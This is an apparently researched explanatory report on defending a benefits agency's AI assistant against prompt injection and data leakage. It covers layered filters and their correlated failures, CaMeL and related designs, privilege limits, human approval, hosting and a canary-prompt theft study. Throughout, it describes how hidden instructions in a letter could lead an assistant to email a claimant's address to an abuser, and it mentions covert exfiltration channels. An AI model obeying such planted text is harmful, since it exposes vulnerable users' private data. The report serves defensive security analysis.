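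Together, the layers flagged 72.9% of the attacks and 13.8% of the harmless scenarios (false positives). To avoid turning away so many people, Patil added a rule that lets a flagged request proceed under closer monitoring unless there is further evidence against it, such as a second flagged message. The false-positive rate falls to 2.9% when only blocked requests count.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench are public collections of harmful requests, and JailbreakBench also includes a matching set of harmless ones. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look suspicious. Patil wrote the other scenarios in the table.

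| Scenarios | Number | Flagged or blocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 40 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Gradual escalation, 10–15 turns | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Slow change of subject, 18–25 turns | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 416 | 71.2% | 16.8% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 100 | 47.0% | 2.0% |
| **All attacks, including types not shown** | **716** | **72.9%** | **29.3%** |
| Harmless conversations with several turns | 150 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
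| JailbreakBench, harmless | 100 | 17.0% | 0% |
| XSTest | 450 | 13.3% | 0% |
| **All harmless, including a type not shown** | **720** | **13.8%** | **2.9%** |

The rule that reduced false positives to 2.9% also reduced the share of attacks blocked to 29.3%. Patil compares CivicShield with other products using the 72.9% and 2.9% figures, but these come from different ways of counting. A fair comparison would pair 72.9% with 13.8%, or 29.3% with 2.9%.

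Patil argues that the flag rate is the relevant figure because in the full design a flagged request would also go through layer 6 and into a queue for human review. That is reasonable if layer 6 works, but the simulation did not include it. Human review would usually happen later, which might be soon enough to correct bad tax advice but not to recover an address that the assistant had already emailed.

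All 21 false positives behind the 2.9% also came from the 150 multi-turn conversations about government services, a rate of 14% for the kind of conversation people would normally have with the benefits agency's assistant. Patil added security-related language to two-fifths of these conversations to make them harder, so the agency's own rate might be lower. Most of the flags came from layer 5, although the written rule for blocking doesn't mention that layer. Patil also used the same 150 conversations to define normal behaviour, which would tend to make the false-positive rate lower than it would be on new ones.

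The layers worked best against attacks spread over many turns. They flagged all 70 of the purely gradual ones, typically about halfway through and before the harmful request arrived. But Patil wrote these attacks as well as the defence. Single requests were tested in both self-written and independent versions, and detection was lower on the independent ones. It fell from 76.7% on self-written requests in the style of HarmBench to 71.2% on the real ones, and from 70.0% to 47.0% for JailbreakBench. Patil reports this drop as evidence of bias in self-written tests. The gradual attacks have no independent version to compare with.

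### Harmful requests and data theft

The simulation left out the zero-trust foundation, the consensus check and human review. It also included no attacker who studied the defences and adapted to them, and no attacks through retrieved documents or tools, although the paper lists both as threats.

The layers were tested without a chatbot, so the main results count suspicious text, not successful attacks. In a small follow-up, Patil gave 30 of the 194 undetected requests to TinyLlama, a very small language model, which complied with 26 of them. From this, Patil estimates that 23.5% of all the attacks would have succeeded. A stronger model would probably refuse more of the requests. The follow-up also tested only whether a model would answer harmful questions, since TinyLlama had no private data to reveal.

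HarmBench and JailbreakBench are poor measures of data theft because they contain requests for things like disinformation and harassment, where the requested text is itself harmful. In a theft, the request may be ordinary, and the harm depends on who receives the answer. For example, a caseworker may routinely ask for a woman's new address, but giving it to her former partner could put her in danger.

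The JailbreakBench results show how much layer 3 depends on vocabulary. It detected all ten requests about malware and hacking but only two of the ten about harassment. In one respect the overall score of 47% understates CivicShield's value, since a benefits agency may not care much whether its filter recognises a sexist email. But someone stealing data can also avoid the language of hacking, as in EchoLeak, where the instructions looked like ordinary business correspondence.

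The landlord's paragraph would mention a tenant, a tenancy and an address. Layer 3 compares a message's similarity to hostile sentences with its similarity to sentences about government services, so these words could make his paragraph look safer. But some of the hostile sentences are about stealing data, and a crude version of the letter might match them.

The test that came closest to being relevant used 40 direct injections, and the layers blocked 60% of them. But in that test, the attacker typed a known attack pattern into the chat. A better test for the benefits agency would be to plant instructions in letters, have claimants ask ordinary questions about their cases, and count how often private data reached the wrong person.

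### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the agency has three layers and each misses 30% of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more or less likely, then all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of attacks, and 27 out of 1,000 get through. But if all three layers miss the same attacks, the second and third add nothing and 300 get through.

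Real layers are likely to be somewhere in between. Engineers often model this with a common cause, something that makes all the layers fail together. Suppose it accounts for 20% of each layer's failures, and the remaining failures are independent. The combined miss rate is then about

0.2 × 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.3)³ = 0.06 + 0.0138 = 0.0738,

or 7.4%. That is much better than one layer, but nearly three times the rate for independent layers. The common cause is responsible for about four-fifths of the remaining failures, and adding similar layers does nothing about it. A fourth layer would reduce the total only to 6.3%, and no number of them could bring it below 6%. Halving each layer's miss rate to 15% would bring three layers down to 3.2%, if the common cause still accounted for a fifth of the failures.

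Patil works through a gradual attack that faces four layers. The estimated chances of getting past them are 30% for the semantic firewall, 15% for the state machine, 20% for anomaly detection and 5% for human review. Multiplying these gives 0.045%. Patil calls this an idealised case, because the first three layers all depend on understanding language and may fail together, and allows for that with the formula

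P = P_independent^(1−ρ) × P_worst^ρ,

where P_independent is the 0.045%, P_worst is the miss rate of the weakest layer and ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete correlation. With the 30% layer as the weakest, the formula gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3% when ρ is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The paper's table instead lists 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2%, which are two to three times as high.

The 8.2% figure contradicts the paper's own assumptions. If human reviewers miss only 5% of attacks, at most 5% can get past all four layers, however closely the failures are related. The 5% is also doubtful, because Patil justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases, and an attack that no automatic layer flags may never reach a reviewer. The three automatic layers alone would miss 0.9% of attacks if their failures were independent, which is 20 times the headline figure. All these inputs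 are estimates, and Patil says measuring the real correlation is essential.

The simulation gives a rough measure of how independent the layers are. On HarmBench, layer 3 missed about 121 requests. Layer 5 flagged 16.8% of all the requests, so if the two layers were independent, it should have caught about 20 of those 121. It caught only one, probably because three of its six statistics (the mean, maximum and variance of the hostility scores) come directly from layer 3. Across all the attacks, layer 3 alone caught 43.6%, while layers 2, 4 and 5 each added about 1% or less that no other layer caught.

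This result weakens another of Patil's arguments, that layers borrowed from different fields will fail independently because they look at different features of an attack. One layer was inspired by firewalls and the other by the immune system, but they share a signal in the simulation, so whether they fail independently depends more on where their data comes from than on which field inspired them.

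*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that layers can fail almost independently. The study tested software that reviews an AI agent's proposed actions before they run, using 560 actions that should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If these failures were independent, both layers would have missed the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have both missed 1.1% of the actions if their failures were independent, but they both missed 5.2%, so when one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

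Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g),

where P_joint is the combined miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. By this measure the two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge just over 2. The three layers in the common-cause example are worth about 2.2.

For an agency with a limited budget, this suggests pairing a language-model filter with fixed rules before paying for a second one. It also means that a product's standalone score is a poor guide to what it would add to existing filters. Yang added a set of cloud-security rules that reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

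The layers' near-independence may not hold against a determined attacker. Nobody in Yang's test tried to evade the layers, and the developers had adjusted the rules to many of the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of cases from an unfamiliar field. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and use the same text to try to mislead the judge.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for independence among their seven safeguards when an attacker did adapt. For two layers that face the same prompt, the combined miss rate is

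p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. Two layers that each miss 30% would together miss 9% if ρ is 0, about 13% if it is 0.2 and 30% if it is 1.

The researchers attacked each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and much the same requests succeeded both times, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from this baseline. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get past the model whichever safeguard is used. The test therefore gave no evidence that the safeguards were independent, but it also couldn't show that their designs caused the shared failures. The 0.62 can't be used in the formula because the attacker used a different prompt against each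 safeguard.

False alarms also accumulate across layers, because any layer can block a harmless request. Patil estimated a combined false-positive rate of 7.8% for all seven CivicShield layers before the flagging rule, but four simplified layers produced 13.8% in the simulation. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate tests that their full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Ordinary claimants would probably be refused less often, because tests of this kind tend to use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

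Layers can also interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test in which researchers wrapped four defences around an AI agent's memory. One defence could no longer reach the stored data and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. If the defence had failed silently, the stack might have appeared to work with one layer missing.

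## The case for limiting what a deceived chatbot can reach

Suppose every filter at the benefits agency fails and the landlord's hidden paragraph deceives the model. He gets the claimant's new address if the model can open her file and email anyone, but not if it can only display text on her screen.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that designers should plan for a deceived chatbot by putting more effort into deterministic controls that limit what the system can do than into keeping hostile text away from the model. To judge the risk, they should imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the chatbot can call. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong choice.

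### Why SQL injection had a cure

The argument starts from a comparison with SQL injection, an attack that is nearly 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites were protected. A decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods, and the attack is now rare.

Parameterised queries could fix SQL injection at its root because a database engine already distinguishes commands, which it executes, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. Programs caused the vulnerability by joining the two into one string before sending it to the engine, so developers only had to keep them separate.

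A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data that developers could use to block prompt injection, so David C thinks the problem may never be completely solved. That judgement is about present models, and someone may yet build one with a real internal boundary between the two.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Slack assistants that Beede tested were ordinary confused deputies, which used their own authority for people who lacked it. Their developers could fix that by making them act with the rights of the person asking. That fix would not stop the landlord, because the claimant is the person asking and she is entitled to her own address. The instruction to email it came from the landlord, but the model cannot reliably separate his words from hers.

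Filters can still help. David C recommends marking outside text to make attacks harder, and warns mainly against products whose sellers promise to stop prompt injection. Willison (2025) is stricter, arguing in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that detecting 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That argument applies best to attackers who can try many times or practise on a copy of the filter, and less to a landlord who sends one letter.

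### Privileges that drop with the source

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An organisation wouldn't let a stranger who emails it use its internal tools, so a model processing the stranger's email shouldn't have those tools either. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* similarly recommends that the functions available to a model change with the data it receives.

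Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers an assistant for incoming email. A claimant writes to say that she has moved and to ask why her payment fell. The rule would apply as follows:

1. Before the email arrives, the assistant has the caseworker's privileges. It can open the files assigned to that caseworker, search the fraud guidance and send email from the agency.
2. Ordinary software establishes who wrote the message. If the claimant sent it while logged in to the agency's website, the software can rely on her identity. If it came as ordinary email, somebody may have forged her address, so the software should treat the author as a stranger.
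3. The software removes tools before the model processes the message. For a logged-in claimant, it leaves access to her own file and the public policy documents. She can't change her bank details without a separate check, so the model can't either. For a stranger, only the public documents remain.
4. The message includes a forwarded email from the landlord. The model is now processing text from two people, so it should keep only the privileges that both of them have. The landlord has no right to her file, and the assistant loses access to it.
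5. The assistant can still summarise the message and suggest that it concerns a move and a housing payment. The caseworker then opens the file, or starts a new session that contains the claimant's identifier but none of the email's text.

The fourth step is the hardest to build, because software can't always tell that part of a message has a different author. Treating all free text from outside as if a stranger wrote it would be safer, but the assistant would then be less helpful to the agency.

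If the model had received the case file before the email, revoking its access to the file would not help, because the contents would already be in its input. The software would have to block every channel out of that session, including links and images, or start a new session.

Taken literally, the rule would also stop the claimant's own assistant from explaining any file that contains a letter from her landlord. A workable version would let the assistant answer on her screen but remove every tool that could send data elsewhere or change a record.

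### Six designs that resist injection

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six designs based on this kind of reasoning. The researchers, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose assistant reliably safe with current models, so each design rules out some tasks. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once it has entered the system, must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

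In the action-selector pattern, the model never receives the results of the actions it selects. It only matches a request to an item on a fixed list, such as "show my latest decision letter" or "open the change-of-address form", and ordinary software carries out the action. The landlord's letter may appear on the claimant's screen, but the model never processes it. The drawback is that the chatbot can't help a claimant whose request isn't on the list.

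In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. It can then process the results of those calls, but the results can't change which actions it takes. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans one calendar lookup and one email. Instructions hidden in the calendar can't add a second email, but they can rewrite the body of the first. Planned actions can also be harmful if an attacker controls the details. For example, a plan to find and move some files could put confidential ones in a public folder.

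The map-reduce pattern prevents one document from influencing how the system handles another. A separate model without tools processes each document and returns an answer, such as yes or no, that is too limited to carry an instruction. If a caseworker wants every letter that mentions a rent increase, a landlord can get his own letter wrongly included, but he can't affect the result for a doctor's letter.

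In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the model that has tools is not allowed to process untrusted text. This privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work. A second, quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, such as "summary 1", and the privileged model can use that name to have the software display the output without receiving its contents.

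With code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a whole program for the task before any untrusted text arrives, and that text is not allowed to alter the program. This allows more complicated tasks than a fixed list of calls. But the text still passes through the program as data, so an attacker may be able to change what an email says.

These five patterns leave the user's own prompt open to attack, which matters if a claimant pastes in a letter with hidden instructions. Context minimisation stops the prompt from influencing the wording of the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a car quote and adds text meant to win a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's message. The model writes its reply from the query results alone, so it can't take account of anything the query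 left out.

The researchers apply the patterns to ten imagined systems as design exercises, not as tests. They find that a fixed plan isn't enough to protect an email assistant. If the user asks for a reply to a hostile email, hidden instructions could make the assistant search for extra confidential details and put them in the reply, encoded in invisible characters. The researchers recommend combining patterns. The benefits agency could use an action selector for anything that sends a letter or changes a record, and a quarantined model to explain correspondence.

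### CaMeL and labels that follow the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. It also fixes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern, where the quarantined model can't call tools but can supply a false detail to a tool that the privileged model has already selected.

According to Willison, CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text when the program calls for it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against the policy for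 that tool.

For example, a caseworker asks the assistant to email a decision letter to the address in the claimant's latest message. That message includes a forwarded email from her former landlord, which contains a hidden instruction to give his email address instead of hers. If the assistant follows the instruction, the landlord receives the letter, which shows where she now lives.

| Step in the program | Result | Label or check |
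|---|---|---|
| Fetch the latest message | Her message, with the landlord's text | Comes from outside |
| Have the reading model extract an email address | The landlord's address | Comes from outside, because the message did |
| Fetch the decision letter | A letter with her new home address | Comes from the case file; only she and agency staff may read it |
| Email the letter to the extracted address | Blocked | The policy requires an address that the agency has verified |

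The attack deceives the reading model, which returns a valid email address, so a format check would have passed it. In the plain dual LLM design, the software would have sent the letter to whatever address it had stored. CaMeL stops the email because of where the address came from.

The interpreter doesn't detect attacks, so the landlord gains nothing by rewording his instruction. But it also sometimes interrupts the caseworker's legitimate work. It would also have stopped the email if the reading model had correctly extracted a new address that the agency hadn't verified. Under the policy Willison describes, the software can ask the user to approve an unknown recipient.

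The separation may also help with privacy. The planning model never receives the contents of the case file, so an outside company could run it while the agency runs a smaller reading model on its own machines.

CaMeL's labels draw on information-flow control, an older branch of computer security. *SPA* (2026) explains the field's two main kinds of label. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from people not authorised to receive it, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs. In the blocked email, the landlord's address fails the integrity check. If the caseworker had typed his address by mistake, it would have passed that check, but a confidentiality check should still have stopped the letter because he isn't one of its permitted readers.

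Some systems combine the labels of everything that a planning model has received. The combined label takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trustworthiness:

(C, I) = (max(C₁, C₂), min(I₁, I₂)),

where C is sensitivity, I is trustworthiness, and the numbers refer to two pieces of text. If a case file is secret and trusted, and the landlord's letter is neither, the model's input as a whole becomes secret and untrusted. The software can then refuse to send email from that session.

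*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a policy of this kind in a system called FORGE. The assistant could open any file, but FORGE blocked its email tool once both untrusted text and sensitive data had reached the model's input. None of the five attacks got data out. When the only defence was a prompt telling the model not to leak data, all five succeeded. Five trials are very few, but the result is unsurprising because a blocked tool doesn't run, no matter what the model outputs.

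Simpler systems do without labels. *PACE* (2026) describes Progent, which enforces least privilege through rules about tool names and the inputs each tool accepts. The benefits agency could write a rule that allows its email tool to send only to the verified address on the claimant's file. That rule would have blocked the landlord too. But it would also block emails to doctors and employers, where labels allow finer distinctions.

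### Checking every request

Zero trust is a design approach in which systems verify every request, regardless of where in the network it comes from. An agency's other systems should therefore not accept a request merely because it came from the agency's own chatbot.

The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, applied this approach to language models in a joint paper in August 2025. Universidad de los Andes' *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policies, lists the paper's six principles:

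- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing, which means running software in an isolated environment
- monitoring, reporting and controlling
- threat intelligence, or information about current attacks
- awareness among the people involved

The principles are voluntary and don't prescribe particular technologies. Two of them, authorisation and sandboxing, most directly limit what a deceived model can reach. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the agency's summary of the paper, also calls for transparent decision-making by the system and human supervision of critical decisions. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports that the paper advises against blindly trusting a model's outputs or automated actions and warns that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation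 follows every principle.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, recommends that software check identity and authorisation afresh for each request. It describes a hypothetical support assistant that looks up customers' accounts, whose operator checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use those old approvals to reach account functions, then move on to the billing and refund systems.

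*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company EPAM Systems built such checks into three prototypes. One answers developers' questions and can call live engineering tools, one handles incoming email, and one translates database code. In all three, the model only proposes an action, and ordinary software controls whether it goes ahead.

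The email system sorts each message, drafts a reply and checks the draft. It then checks whether it is allowed to take the proposed action, and either takes it or pauses for a person's approval. A pause can last for days, so the system saves its state and can resume after a machine fails. It ties each approval to a particular person and action, which should keep anyone from reusing the approval for another email. It also prevents a repeated request from sending the same email twice.

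At the benefits agency, a proposal to email a decision letter would go through at least two checks. The first would confirm that the request had the right fields in the right format, and the second that this caseworker may send this letter to this recipient. The landlord's address would pass the first check, so protection depends on the second, and the agency has to write the rule for it.

The prototypes show that developers can build this separation into business software, but they are weak evidence of how well it withstands attacks. The researchers tested the email system's sorting on 40 labelled messages and its guardrails on 29 cases, and they make no claim about performance at full scale.

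### Human approval

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, it usually falls back on asking a person. *PACE* describes one system, RTBAS, that does this whenever its automatic screening can't confirm that a tool call follows the confidentiality and integrity rules.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators, never the AI system, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could cause the model to classify an action as too minor to need it. The agencies recommend requiring approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also recommend that software hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, since an intruder may use such a request to hide an attack.

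They go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Read literally, this rules out an assistant that acts on its own with benefit claimants' files, even if a human approves its actions. An assistant that only explains a file on the screen and opens forms for the claimant to complete might fall outside their definition of agentic AI, because it would not act on its own.

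Approval works only if the reviewer can see what is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that checking an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface. Even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters, so the agency's software should remove them before sending anything. It should also show the caseworker the actual recipient and the full text, rather than only the model's summary, because a deceived model's summary could mislead.

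People also get tired. A caseworker who approves 50 legitimate emails a day approves more than 10,000 a year, and may hardly look at the one that goes to the landlord. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest reducing the number of approval requests by sorting actions into three tiers. An action that only reads open data would need just a basic check of where its inputs came from. A change within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder, would need a quick confirmation if any input was untrusted. Sending email outside the organisation, or doing anything irreversible, would need the full checks and approval with more than one proof of identity. They haven't tested these tiers on CaMeL. The idea is sensible, but at the benefits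 agency nearly every email would fall into the strictest tier, so the caseworker would still have many to approve.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

The landlord can still lie to the claimant. If his letter says she owes him £900, the quarantined model can include this in its summary, and the software will display it because she is allowed to read the letter. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks the data going into tools but doesn't inspect the final answer. They worry that the assistant could repeat a document's hidden instruction to a person, who then carries it out.

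The paper recommends scanning answers for suspicious links and instructions, which reintroduces a filter. The labels could also help, because they record where each piece of text came from. The interpreter could use them to display the claim under a heading such as "From your landlord's letter". The claimant might still believe it, but she would be less likely to think the agency had confirmed it.

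Restrictions based on a user's rights also do little to protect data that the user is allowed to see. For example, the attacker in EchoLeak could take emails and files the employee was entitled to open. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest, so it is not designed to stop a former partner who has the claimant's password. It also would not stop a caseworker from looking up a neighbour's file if that file is assigned to the caseworker.

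The agency can reduce the loss by giving each session only some of the user's access rights, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. A caseworker may be responsible for 200 files but normally needs one at a time. If the software limits each session to one file, a deceived assistant can't reveal the other 199.

Some information can escape without any text leaving the system. Tallam and Miller describe a program that repeats a harmless action a number of times set by a secret value. If the benefits agency's assistant fetched a page from an outside website once for each child in a household, the site's owner could count the visits to learn how many children there were, even though the labels on the page's address would look harmless. The agency could prevent this by limiting repetition or combining the visits into a single request.

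Finally, someone has to write the policies, and *SPA* warns that when each tool has its own detailed policy, protection depends on every one being correct and complete. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of connected systems to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. After two decades in application security, Willison admits he has not fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions.

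A small mistake in the policy can be enough to leak private information. Suppose the agency's policy lets the assistant send a decision letter to any email address on the claimant's file, because its writer was thinking of the claimant's own contact details. Her file also includes a letter from her landlord with his email address at the top. His address would satisfy the policy, so the interpreter would send him the decision letter, which contains her new address.

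## The case for keeping data under the organisation's control

Suppose the benefits agency corrects that policy, and the interpreter now blocks anything being sent to the landlord. If an outside company runs the models, that company still receives text from the claimant's file when she asks about her case. One of its employees might read the text, an intruder on its servers might copy it, or the company might forward it to a firm the agency has never heard of. A permission check at the agency can't prevent this, because the agency sends the text to the company on purpose.

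Some security specialists therefore care most about whose machines process the data. The landlord's attack exposes one claimant, and the agency's logs would contain the letter that caused it. An intruder at the provider could copy every claimant's prompts, and the agency's logs would show nothing unusual. The provider may not notice either. When the security company Dragos found thieves inside three inference providers in 2026, none of the three had known about them.

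### Who can read a prompt

Self-hosting keeps prompts on the agency's own machines, so no outside company needs to receive them. The agency's administrators can still read them, and so can anyone who breaks into its network. The agency has to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their most capable models that way. It also has to check that its settings keep the processing local. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that Ollama, a program for running open models locally, has a cloud mode that moves the processing to outside machines.

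In a certified government cloud, an outside company owns the machines and has been found to meet security requirements set by a public authority. Since 2022, the requirements of France's scheme, SecNumCloud, have also aimed to protect customers' data from non-European laws. Certification reduces the risk that the cloud company's administrators will misuse their access, but does not remove it.

A commercial service under contract usually offers less control over the machines but more choice of models. The contract may include zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI promises this to eligible customers who connect their own software to its models (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also says that its staff cannot review these customers' content and that it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless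 they opt in.

Even with zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's software has to process each prompt in readable form, so ZDR only shortens the time in which somebody could steal it. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 prompts a day and an intruder spends 18 days on the provider's servers. With ZDR, the intruder can take the 180,000 prompts sent during those days. If the provider had also stored the previous year's prompts, the intruder could take another 3.65 million.

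Confidential computing is meant to protect the prompt during processing too. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, with a key that the machine's owner can't read. The hardware also signs a record of the software it has loaded. Before sending a prompt, the agency's software can compare that record with a version it trusts, a step called attestation. The provider's administrators could then switch the machine off but should not be able to read what it is processing.

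Inside the protected area, however, the prompt is ordinary text. NEAR AI (2026), which sells confidential processing, disclosed that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs models on its servers. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including some in confidential mode. Attestation can confirm that a server is running the expected software, but not that the software is free of flaws.

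Some organisations reach a model through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many providers. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and the answer.

| Arrangement | Who could read a prompt | What the agency depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Its own administrators; an intruder in its network | Its own staff to configure and patch the system |
| Certified government cloud | The same people, plus the cloud company's administrators | The certification, and its own configuration |
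| Commercial service with ZDR | The provider and any subcontractors during processing; an intruder there | The provider's promises and security |
| Encrypted processing | Anyone who takes over the software in the protected area | The hardware, attestation and that software |
| Router or marketplace | Every company between the agency and the model | Companies it may not be able to identify |

GOV.UK Chat doesn't fit neatly into one row, because it runs a commercial model in cloud accounts that GDS controls.

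### ANSSI's hosting recommendations

In recommendation R11, ANSSI advises organisations to choose hosting that matches the system's security needs during training, deployment and production. The recommendation covers data in storage, in transit and during processing. ANSSI does not tell every organisation to run its own model, but it considers a model as sensitive as the data used to train it. An organisation that trains a model on case files in a secure building therefore shouldn't run it on a less secure server.

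Under R12, each of the three phases should have its own physical servers or at least its own hypervisors (the programs that run several virtual machines on one physical machine). ANSSI is slightly more flexible about storage and accepts logical separation on shared disks as a minimum.

Under R13, a system on the internet needs a reverse proxy to receive its requests, with firewalls in front of the proxy and between the proxy and the AI system. ANSSI advises against putting the firewalls, proxy and log server on the same hypervisor, since an intruder who took it over could disable them all.

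R14 covers the public cloud, where customers share a provider's infrastructure. ANSSI recommends a SecNumCloud service if the data is sensitive, if the system is critical to the organisation, or if its users are not trusted. The benefits agency meets at least the first and last conditions, because it handles case files and anyone can make a claim. A French equivalent of GOV.UK Chat would probably meet the last condition, even though its documents are public.

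R15 covers the fallback without AI. R16 concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), which run most large models and can hold sensitive data in memory while they work. ANSSI wants an organisation to dedicate its GPUs to the AI system rather than share them with other business applications. Several models can share a GPU only if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. If the system uses virtual machines, their hypervisor should also be dedicated to the AI system, or the hardware should restrict which machines can access the GPU's memory.

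At the benefits agency, a model that explains case files therefore shouldn't share a GPU with one that answers general questions about public policy. Ordinary pay-per-use services run many customers' prompts on the same processors, so an agency that followed R16 literally would have to rent dedicated processors or buy its own.

Some governments have simpler rules for their staff. Taiwan's cabinet bars its staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI. It allows closed models on the government's own premises once somebody has confirmed that the environment is secure, depending on how the data is classified. Hong Kong tells staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms.

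### Two million prompts with false secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how researchers at Dragos, a company that mainly protects industrial systems, tested what happens to prompts after a customer sends them. From July to November 2026, they sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are secrets that exist nowhere else, such as a web link, a password or a key to an empty AWS account. The AWS keys worked, and the accounts recorded every attempt to use them.

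Suppose a key was sent in only one request, at 10:02 on 24 October, with zero data retention switched on. If someone tries the key two hours later, Dragos can look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting used for that request, but any company on the route could have leaked the key.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the researchers mapped the routes. They included the address of an image on Dragos' server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. They also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, so the final message showed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

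A pattern across many keys can point to one provider. In the largest breach, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to the same provider in a few short periods in late October, one per request. Thieves took all of them. Some were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the thieves were copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies notes that a retention setting could not have protected these requests if the theft happened before the setting took effect.

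Dragos also found thieves at two other hosting providers, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July. Some of the requests stolen there had been marked ZDR. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers were processing them alongside the test prompts.

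The thieves tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to create their own users. They made tens of thousands of requests to AWS in all. One thief seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both together.

Some sellers of AI processing collected prompts without having to break in. They used an open marketplace that sends each request to whichever seller offers the lowest price, and they turned on logging to record the prompts they received. In one case, someone on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. Dragos also found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Its operator later told Dragos that it had stopped doing this.

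McDaniel (2026) adds in *Dragos Canary Study* that one seller inserted about 1,000 hidden tokens into every prompt. A company that can read a prompt on its way to the model can usually change it too, so the benefits agency could receive wrong answers as well as lose data.

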